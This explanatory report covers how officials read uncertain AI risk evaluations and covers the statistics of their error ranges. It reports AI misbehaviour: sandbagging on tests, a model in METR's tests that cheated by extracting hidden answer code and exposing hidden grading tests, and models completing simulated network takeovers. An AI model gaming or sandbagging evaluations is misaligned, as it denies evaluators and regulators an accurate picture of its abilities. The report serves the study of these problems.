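# How decision-makers update on uncertain AI risk evidence, and how evaluations should report their range

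## Evaluations, ranges and the officials who read them

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an artificial intelligence model can do or tends to do. Governments use evaluations to find out whether a new model could break into a computer network, work for long stretches without supervision, or help someone make a chemical weapon. The results are usually uncertain because scores have margins of error, specialists disagree about what they mean, and two teams testing the same model can get different answers. Officials still have to make decisions with this evidence, and how they interpret it depends on both its strength and how the testers report it.

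### What a test measures

The most familiar kind of evaluation is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a new benchmark that the data company Scale AI built with the US government's testing body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design and synthesis procedures, all involving chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts chose the questions, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models still answered most of the questions they had flagged as open to misuse.

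The 67% figure is the share of correct answers. It does not measure the probability that an amateur with access to the model ends up with something dangerous, which is much closer to what an official wants to know. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for this problem, because performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. The report cites a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The warmer models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as the more reliable models.

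Other methods are less uniform but more realistic. In red-teaming, evaluators act as attackers and adapt their approach to the system. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes open-world evaluation, in which researchers give AI agents (systems that act over many steps with little supervision) messy real tasks and then read the logs, where they may find shortcuts and odd behaviour that an automated score would hide. Finding no problems with either method provides little reassurance. Bengio and colleagues point out that red teams often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or limited access to the model.

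### Who runs the tests, and who reads the results

Developers test their own models and usually publish the results in a "system card", a document that accompanies a new model and also describes its training and limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes these first-party tests from tests by contractors the developer hires and tests by third parties with no commercial tie to the developer. The third group is small. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the entire dedicated workforce for safety evaluation, including government institutes, is probably a few hundred full-time staff.

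Developers also decide which outsiders may test their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, and a researcher who probes too hard can lose access or face legal threats. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. By November, there was already friction over what those evaluators may publish, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An official reading a third-party result therefore has to weigh both what the evaluators found and what the developer let them look at.

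Some governments test AI systems themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the UK AI Security Institute reports having more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, gets $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to the Associated Press text in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CAISSI also stopped publishing its safety reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Critics fear that this will let politicians soften or bury findings, while others think it could bring the centre more attention and money. Either way, people outside the executive branch now have less access to the results of American government tests.

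More public testing is coming elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts thirty legal or policy provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation. Another twenty-three set up institutes, test environments or reporting cycles without requiring a particular method. The European Commission has committed to funding an EU evaluation capacity by 2027.

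The officials who read evaluations do different jobs. Legislators and ministers want to know whether to write new rules, and advisers summarise long documents for them in a page. Regulators check whether developers have met their legal duties, such as the requirements in the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law, SB 53, to share certain information about risk. Officials responsible for power grids or hospitals can use a worrying result as an early warning and strengthen their defences before the capability spreads. Bengio and colleagues write that companies and governments also rely partly on evaluations when they decide whether and how a model should be released. In the United States, the link between government testing and release is voluntary and hard to inspect. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework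 for testing models before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the White House had finalised that framework in August without publishing it.

Few of these people will ever see a raw test log. What reaches them is a write-up, often a summary of a write-up.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the most ambitious write-up of this sort. It came out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending governments agreed to support a shared scientific assessment. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the work, with contributions from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is meant to help policymakers through what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", but it makes no policy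 recommendations.

AI systems gain capabilities quickly, they write, while "evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess". Officials who act early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", but waiting for conclusive data "can leave society vulnerable to potentially serious negative impacts". This problem arises because, by the same account, the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

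Rules adopted early can miss later developments, as rules based on computing power have. Several governance schemes use the amount of computation that went into training a model to decide whether it needs extra risk management. Developers then found that they could also raise a model's capabilities by letting it compute for longer while it answers, which a threshold on training does not capture. Waiting has a drawback too, even for a careful reader, because published evidence ages. The evidence in the 2026 report stops at December 2025, so an official who relied on it in autumn 2026 was working from material most of a year old.

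Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two sources. Some evidence does not exist yet because researchers cannot reliably predict or explain what a model will do. Companies hold other evidence internally, including what data they trained on, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests. Research may fill the gaps in the science, but when a developer already has the answer an official lacks, disclosure would be faster than more research.

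International bodies now share this idea. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) left policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that "remain ambiguous". In July 2026, the *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said that the chance to act may have passed before the evidence settles. The panel's press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), added that governments often face conflicting sources of evidence.

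The choice between acting too early and acting too late is a bit starker than the decisions people actually face. In 2025 several developers could not rule out, after testing, that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards rather than withholding them or waiting for proof. Governments can often take intermediate steps too, though people disagree about whether uncertainty is itself a reason to wait. To choose among these steps, decision-makers need a rough idea of how likely the danger is and how much a new result should change that estimate.

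### Estimates and intervals

A point estimate is the single number that evaluators give as their best estimate of a quantity. For the best model on DualChem, the point estimate is 67%.

A confidence interval puts limits around such a number. Suppose the 600 questions are a random draw from all the questions of that kind that experts might have written, and the model answers each one once. The usual formula then gives a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 71%. The 95% describes the method. If evaluators repeatedly drew a fresh set of 600 questions and built an interval from each set, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, although most people who have not studied statistics, and a fair number who have, read it that way.

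A credible interval does have that meaning. It contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and what the analyst believed beforehand. An analyst who began by thinking every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely would get a 95% credible interval for DualChem that is again about 63% to 71%. The two kinds of interval agree here because there is plenty of data and the starting belief is vague. They could differ widely with twenty questions and a firm prior opinion.

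Both intervals, as calculated here, cover only the chance variation in which questions were selected. The range of an estimate is the full set of values that the evidence leaves open, so it also includes doubts about whether the testers used good prompts, gave the model suitable tools or scored its answers correctly. The range can therefore be very wide even when the confidence interval is narrow.

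### Bayes' rule in odds form

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two and is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9.

The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E,

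P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

or, in words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

An official who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model could give an amateur serious help with a chemical weapon has prior odds of 1 to 9. A test then raises an alarm that is ten times as likely for a model with the capability as for one without it. Multiplying the prior odds by ten gives posterior odds of 10 to 9, which is a probability of 10/19, or about 53%.

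Counting cases makes the result easier to see. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the dangerous capability. The test raises an alarm for 80% of the dangerous models, which is 80, and for 8% of the 900 harmless ones, which is 72. Of the 152 alarms, 80 are genuine, which is again about 53%. An official who hears only that the test "catches 80% of dangerous models" cannot work this out, because the answer depends just as much on how often harmless models set off the alarm. If they also did so 80% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the alarm would carry no information.

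The example also shows how two sensible people can reach different conclusions from the same result. A colleague who began at even odds would multiply by the same 10 and reach 10 to 1, or about 91%. Both have used the evidence correctly, but they disagreed before the test, and a single result with a likelihood ratio of 10 is not strong enough to remove that disagreement.

### What "ambiguous evidence" covers

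People call evidence ambiguous in at least three situations, and it pays to keep them apart.

The result may be imprecise. If a model solves six out of ten tasks, the standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for its success rate. Imprecision usually moves the likelihood ratio towards 1, and more testing of the same kind makes the result more precise.

A precise result can still have more than one explanation. If a model fails all of 500 hazardous tasks, it may lack the skill, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, or it may have underperformed under test conditions, which researchers have produced in experiments and call "sandbagging". Another 500 tasks in the same format would not show which explanation is right, but a different kind of test might.

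Sources can also disagree. A developer may rate a model below a danger threshold in its system card, while a government institute that tested the same model rates it above. Even if both documents are precise and clear, the reader has to judge how far to trust each tester and whether the two share a weakness, such as the same limited access to the model.

Decision theorists use "ambiguity" more narrowly, to mean uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, such as when nobody knows how reliable a source is. Ambiguity can arise in any of the three situations, and a single evaluation can involve all three at once.

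An evaluation result passes through an estimate, a report and a reader's beliefs before it informs a decision. For example, evaluators ask a model 600 chemistry questions and estimate a score of 67%, with a range of 63% to 71%. Someone puts the score in a report, which may or may not include the range or explain how the testers prompted the model. An adviser who already has a view reads the report and changes that view a lot, a little or not at all. A minister who has read only the adviser's note then decides whether to ask for more safeguards.

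## Where the range in an AI evaluation result comes from

The interval of 63% to 71% around the best DualChem score accounts only for chance variation. The software the testers wrapped around the model, the grader, the rule for what counts as a success and the choice of tasks can each change a score by much more than that. There is no formula for the last step, estimating real-world harm from a score.

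### The sample of test items

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to apply the standard error, a routine tool in other sciences, to tests of language models. He treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a vast pool of similar questions that nobody has written down. The test score then estimates the score on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically land from the truth. For n questions marked right or wrong, with a share p correct,

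SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 60% of 200 items right, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, or about 7 points, so it runs from 53% to 67%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many items, or 800, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items.

Officials often want to know whether a new model is better than the last one. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which replaces the usual intervals with Bayesian credible intervals, recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals do not overlap. This rule is safe but discards information. Two intervals of plus or minus 7 points separate only when the scores are 14 points apart. But the standard error of the difference between the scores is √(3.5² + 3.5²), about 4.9 points, so a gap of 10 points is already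 hard to attribute to chance. Miller compares the models question by question. Models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question removes this shared variation. In one of his worked examples, this cuts the variance by a third.

### Small tests and results of zero

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. Specialised tests often have too few items for this to hold, since experts have to write each one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations in which they knew the model's true ability. The usual "95%" interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

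The formula fails when a model gets everything wrong. Then p is 0, the standard error is 0 and the interval has no width, which would imply that even a handful of failures proves the model can never succeed. This matters for safety because evaluations often find no dangerous behaviour.

The correct bound is easy to work out. If the behaviour occurs in a share q of all runs, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

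q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 clean runs, this gives an upper bound of 9.5%. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer, here 10%.) Thirty clean runs are therefore still compatible with a behaviour that occurs in about one run in eleven, which would happen every day in a model with thousands of users. Getting the bound below 1% takes 299 clean runs.

For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend switching to either the Wilson interval, an older formula that works well near 0% and 100%, or a Bayesian credible interval. Another popular method, the bootstrap, redraws the test's own results thousands of times to see how much the average moves. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that, in nearly all cases with fewer than 100 items, bootstrap intervals missed the true value more often than their stated confidence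 level implies. The number of items needed depends on what the testers measure. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) compared interval methods on 24 real imaging tasks and found that a reliable interval took anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand cases. The models in that study read scans rather than text, so the exact numbers do not apply to language models, but the "95%" label on a language model's interval can also be wrong.

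### Differences between runs

A language model generates text partly at random, so it can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this with 60,000 attempts at SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 reported software problems for agents to fix. They ran each set-up ten times without changing anything, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, as much as many of the improvements that developers announce. Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, did not help, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small differences.

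An agent's score on a single task varies far more between runs than its average across tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, one agent earned 19 of 28 points on an expenses task in one run and none in another. Scores varied most on complex tasks, where an early mistake can spoil many later steps.

The ordinary standard error does cover this variation, provided that the model attempts each item once. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

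Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's average success rate on a question, so Var(x) measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and E[σ²] is the average randomness in the model's answers to the same question. With one attempt per question, the variation in scores includes both. On one of the set-ups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the average score was 34.4%. The formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score, while whole runs typically varied by 1.5 points.

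Asking every question K times divides by K only the variance that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. If question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second attempt at each question cuts the total variance by a third, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. After a few repeats, testers can reduce the variance more by adding new questions.

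Repeats also show that "the model's success rate" can mean different things. The agent that solved 34.4% of the tasks on the first attempt solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. The 52.9% is the relevant figure if an attacker can keep trying, and the 15.5% if a hospital needs the software to work every time.

### Related items

The standard error above assumes that items are independent, but test writers often produce them in groups, such as five questions about one passage or several versions of a sum with different numbers. A model that gets one item in a group right will probably get the others right too.

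Survey statisticians correct for this with a "design effect". For groups of m items whose results have a correlation of ρ within a group,

variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose the 200 items in the earlier example come in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group. The variance rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the standard error by √2.2, about 1.48. The interval widens from plus or minus 7 points to plus or minus 10. The 200 items carry about as much information as 91 unrelated ones.

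Two tests with the same number of problems can produce scores that vary by very different amounts, depending on how many templates the problems come from. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew 100 problems from a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants from each template. When the problems came from 100 different templates, the standard deviation of scores across draws was 2.7 points. When they were ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval was the same width in both cases, and in the second it contained the true score only about half the time.

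Miller recommends "clustered" standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test results themselves. On one reading-comprehension test, they were three times as large as the naive ones. But they need a decent number of groups. Bowyer and colleagues and Qiu both found that with only a few groups, corrections based on the test's own data still gave intervals that were too narrow. Qiu instead takes the correlation from earlier results on similar tests, which brought the coverage of his intervals for first-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. His method was less reliable for scores that count a success in any of 16 attempts.

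The correlation is also hard to guess. In Qiu's data it was about 0.74 for problems that share a template, but 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository.

Hierarchical Bayesian models deal with this structure directly. The analyst assumes that each group of tasks has its own success rate and that these rates come from a common distribution, whose centre and spread the model also estimates. The estimate for a group with plenty of data stays close to that group's own average, while the estimate for a group with three successes in three tasks falls well below 100% because the model pulls it towards the other groups. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) used this kind of analysis to examine whether testers can end an evaluation early without changing its conclusions. It compared full runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs cut short, then pooled the comparisons in a single hierarchical model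 instead of judging each one separately.

Pooling can also mislead. If a model is dangerous in one narrow field and harmless elsewhere, pooling pulls the dangerous result towards the average and understates the risk in that field. With very few groups, it is also hard to estimate how much the groups differ, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's assumptions.

### Elicitation

These corrections all apply to one fixed test, but elicitation changes the test itself. Elicitation is the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out what a model can do.

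In data from Bjarnason and colleagues, the model Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of 500 software problems when it used their own simple agent program, and 34.9% of the same problems when it used another program called R2E-Gym. A sampling interval around either score would extend about 4 points each way, which is too narrow to reflect the 29-point difference made by the choice of program.

Testers sometimes limit models on purpose. In its main set of cyber tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs models in a simple agent program and gives them a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) for each task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that these limits make the results understate what models can do, but keep them comparable over time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within the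 budget. When AISI removed the cap, the model also solved the remaining task on every attempt.

Elicitation errors mostly make a model look less capable than it is. Testers who use poor tools or stop too soon will miss abilities that a more determined user would find, but they will rarely find abilities that do not exist. A high score is therefore better evidence that a model can do something than a low score is that it cannot.

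### Grading

Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but long written answers require judgement, and testers increasingly use another language model to grade them. These AI graders have known biases, such as scoring longer or more confident answers higher. Grading more answers narrows the interval around the result but does not reduce the bias.

Researchers usually check an AI judge against a few human markers and, if the two agree well, use the judge's marks without adjustment. Arawjo tested that practice in simulations where no real difference existed. For most measures of agreement on five-point scales, the risk of finding a false difference was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which textbooks call "almost perfect". This is probably because such a judge makes few random errors, so any remaining consistent bias is easily mistaken for a real difference.

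He recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses human marks to measure the judge's bias and remove it. In its simplest form,

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human mark − judge's mark) on a random sample

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 2,000 answers. Humans mark a random sample of 100 and pass 62, while the judge passed 69 of the same 100, so the corrected score is 70 − 7 = 63%. The corrected score has a wider interval than the judge's raw score because the correction is estimated from only 100 answers. The sample has to be random, because if people mark whichever answers are quickest to read, they learn about the judge's bias only on short answers.

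### METR's time horizons

Graders can agree about everything a model did and still disagree about how to score it. The clearest example comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. For some tasks it relies on estimates instead. An AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. In simplified form,

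P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time that a human expert needs, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has even odds of success on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

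In 2025 the best models had horizons of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

"At least 16 hours" marks the point where the tasks stop being informative. It is not a lower bound, because the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. If a model passes nearly all the longest tasks in a test, the data cannot show where its success rate would drop to one half, so the upper end of the interval could be almost any value.

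METR (2026) reported that when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent program. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used for grading.

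METR calculated the horizon under three rules:

| What METR did with cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted them as failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted them as successes | over 270 hours | far beyond what the tasks can measure |

The choice of scoring rule changes the estimate by a factor of about 24. Under the usual rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95% sampling interval of 5 to 40 hours, which spans a factor of eight. That interval is properly calculated, but an official who saw only those figures would not know that scoring the same attempts differently gives an estimate nearly seven times the interval's upper limit.

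Each rule for scoring cheating has some merit. Counting it as failure measures whether the model can do the work as set, which an employer would want to know. Counting it as success makes some sense for security, because attackers look for unintended ways in, though a model that finds an answer in a poorly secured test has not shown that it could do 270 hours of programming. Discarding the attempts also affects the result, though it sounds neutral. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that provide most of the information, which is why the upper limit of that interval is more than five working years.

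The choice of rule also changes Sol's ranking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Under either of the other rules, Sol would rank ahead of both.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol's abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based that judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and very little on the time horizon.

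### The choice of tasks

Both METR and AISI have run short of difficult tasks. In AISI's main set of cyber tests, only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even within the token budget. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too high, every horizon that depends on them is too.

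AISI calculates its intervals by resampling both tasks and runs 1,000 times. This is better than resampling runs alone because it also shows how much the result depends on which tasks of this kind happened to be in the set. It cannot show how a model would do on kinds of tasks that are not in the set. METR has measured time horizons in other fields and found similar growth but very different levels. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

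Estimates of a trend are more robust than estimates of a model's level. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. If the human times were all off by the same factor, every model's horizon would shift by that factor, but the doubling time would stay the same. Even so, AISI's estimate three months earlier had been eight months, and the next two models after the February estimate exceeded both trends.

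### Ten attempts on a simulated network

AISI also runs tests that look more like a real attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model completed it in 6 of 10.

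Ten attempts are too few to establish that a rise from 3 successes to 6 reflects a doubling of the underlying success rate. The exact method for small samples gives an interval containing every success rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 out of 10, and about 26% to 88% for 6 out of 10. Any rate between 26% and 65% is therefore consistent with both results.

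Comparing the two versions directly is more informative than looking at the overlap. Of the nine completions in 20 attempts, the newer version had six and the older had three. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant by conventional standards. A Bayesian who began with no view about either success rate would now put the probability that the newer version is better at about 90%. The two figures are compatible because the 37% assumes there was no improvement, whereas the 90% is the probability that there was one. Together they support the conclusion that the newer version is probably better, by an unknown amount.

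The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, from a much stronger one that AISI tested later. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. An official comparing two reports on "Mythos Preview" needs to check which version each group tested, because the name covers models of quite different strength.

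All ten attempts were on one network, so this is the extreme case of related items. The interval of 7% to 65% describes only what would happen if AISI ran the same test again, not the share of company networks that the model could take over, for which the sample size is one. Counting steps measures progress more finely (the checkpoint in AISI's first report averaged 22 of the 32, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6), but later steps depend on earlier ones, so 320 steps over ten attempts are far from 320 independent results.

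### From a test score to a risk

"The Last Ones" is also an easier target than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended and vulnerable systems where the attacker is already inside the network, and said it could not be sure how the model would do against well-defended systems.

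Other features of the test may instead make its result understate what an attacker could do. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and performance was still rising at that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. At the two ends of the interval for 3 out of 10, the same calculation gives about 29% and over 99%. On a defended network the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the defenders. Nobody knows the net effect of these differences, and more testing on the same network would not reveal it.

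Failures are just as hard to interpret. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI reported on could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers and never showed what it could do in the rest.

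Even a perfect measure of success against real defences would leave out who gets access to the model, how many of them want to attack something, what they target and how fast the victims recover. Researchers can test some of this by randomly giving some people access to a model and comparing their results with those of people without it, as one trial in biology did. Intelligence agencies may know something about attackers' intentions. Officials depend on expert judgement for the rest, and the interval reported with the test score does not cover errors in that judgement. AISI plans to build simulated networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, which would at least let it measure how much the lack of defenders in tests matters.

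## Bayesian updating and the effect of limited processing

When an official receives a result with its range, Bayes' rule determines how far it should move her view, provided she can say what she believed beforehand and how sure she was. In experiments on problems of this kind, people given every number they need usually update less than the rule requires when the evidence is strong, and often more when it is weak. The several explanations for this are all based on limits to attention and calculation, but they imply different ways to make people's updating more accurate.

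### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that supports two quite different headlines. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI tools. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

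The preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles). Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter, raising it to more than two and a half times, or anything in between. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

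Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. People with AI also got further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked.

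"AI gave novices no advantage" and "AI made novices 40% more successful" each fairly describe part of this trial. An official can form a better judgment than either statement gives by combining the pooled estimate with what she already believed.

### The update weight

Suppose her prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) and the result has normally distributed error. Bayes' rule then reduces to a weighted average:

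k = prior variance / (prior variance + result variance)

posterior mean = prior mean + k × (result − prior mean)

The update weight k is how far a decision-maker should move from her old estimate toward the new result, as a fraction of the distance between them. If she had only a vague idea beforehand, her prior variance is large and k is close to 1. If the result is much less precise than her prior, k is close to 0.

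Ratios need a logarithmic scale, on which doubling and halving are equally far from no effect. Say the official's prior is centred on a doubling of success, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. She is then 95% sure that the true ratio lies between 0.75 and 5.3. That would have been reasonable in mid-2025. The trial's planners assumed a ratio of 2.1, and the biologists and experienced forecasters who predicted its outcome expected success rates of 12% and 27%, a ratio of 2.25.

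The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 is 1.26 wide in logarithms. A 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the result has a standard deviation of 0.32 and a variance of about 0.10. The prior variance is 0.5², or 0.25. This gives

k = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.104) ≈ 0.71

She should move 71% of the way from 2 to 1.4 on the logarithmic scale, to about 1.55. Her new 95% interval runs from 0.91 to 2.64.

Her probabilities for particular claims change by very different amounts. Her probability that AI at least doubles novices' success should fall from 50% before the trial to about 18% after it, while her probability that AI helps at all should rise from 92% to 95%. A colleague who expected no effect, and was just as unsure, should raise their estimate from 1 to about 1.27. The two correctly move in opposite directions after reading the same page because they started from different beliefs.

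This calculation is approximate because it treats the published credible interval as if it came from the data alone. The interval also reflects the prior in the trial team's model, which the official's calculation counts as evidence. The error is small if that prior was vague. The calculation also combines the planners' and forecasters' predictions for the whole three-task sequence with an estimate of 1.4 for a single typical task. Using the pooled model's estimate for the sequence, 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), would put the official at about 1.5. If she distrusts post-hoc analysis and uses only the registered outcome, k falls to 0.40 and she ends up at about 1.4, with a wider interval of roughly 0.65 to 2.9. She cannot update on both results as if they were separate evidence, because they come from the same 153 people.

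The formula can also include uncertainty that the published interval leaves out. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, because models and their users both improve. An official who wants to know about the models of late 2026 could allow for this by adding variance to the result. If she adds 0.25, k drops from 0.71 to 0.41. She would probably also want to raise the estimate, though no formula gives the amount.

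### A price on changing belief

Few people do this arithmetic when they read a report. *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating* (Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) derives the best update for someone for whom changing a belief takes effort.

Call the person's prior q₀, the correct Bayesian posterior p, and the belief she ends up with q. To measure how far apart two beliefs are, Zhu and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q‖p), which is the average of log(q/p) when q supplies the probabilities. It is zero when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they separate. The person chooses q to minimise

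D(q‖p) + c × D(q‖q₀)

The first term penalises her for ending up far from the right answer, and the second penalises her by c for each unit she moves from where she began.

The solution takes only a few lines. Writing out both divergences, the quantity to minimise is the average, under q, of

(log q − log p) + c(log q − log q₀)

which equals

(1 + c) × [log q − (log p + c log q₀)/(1 + c)]

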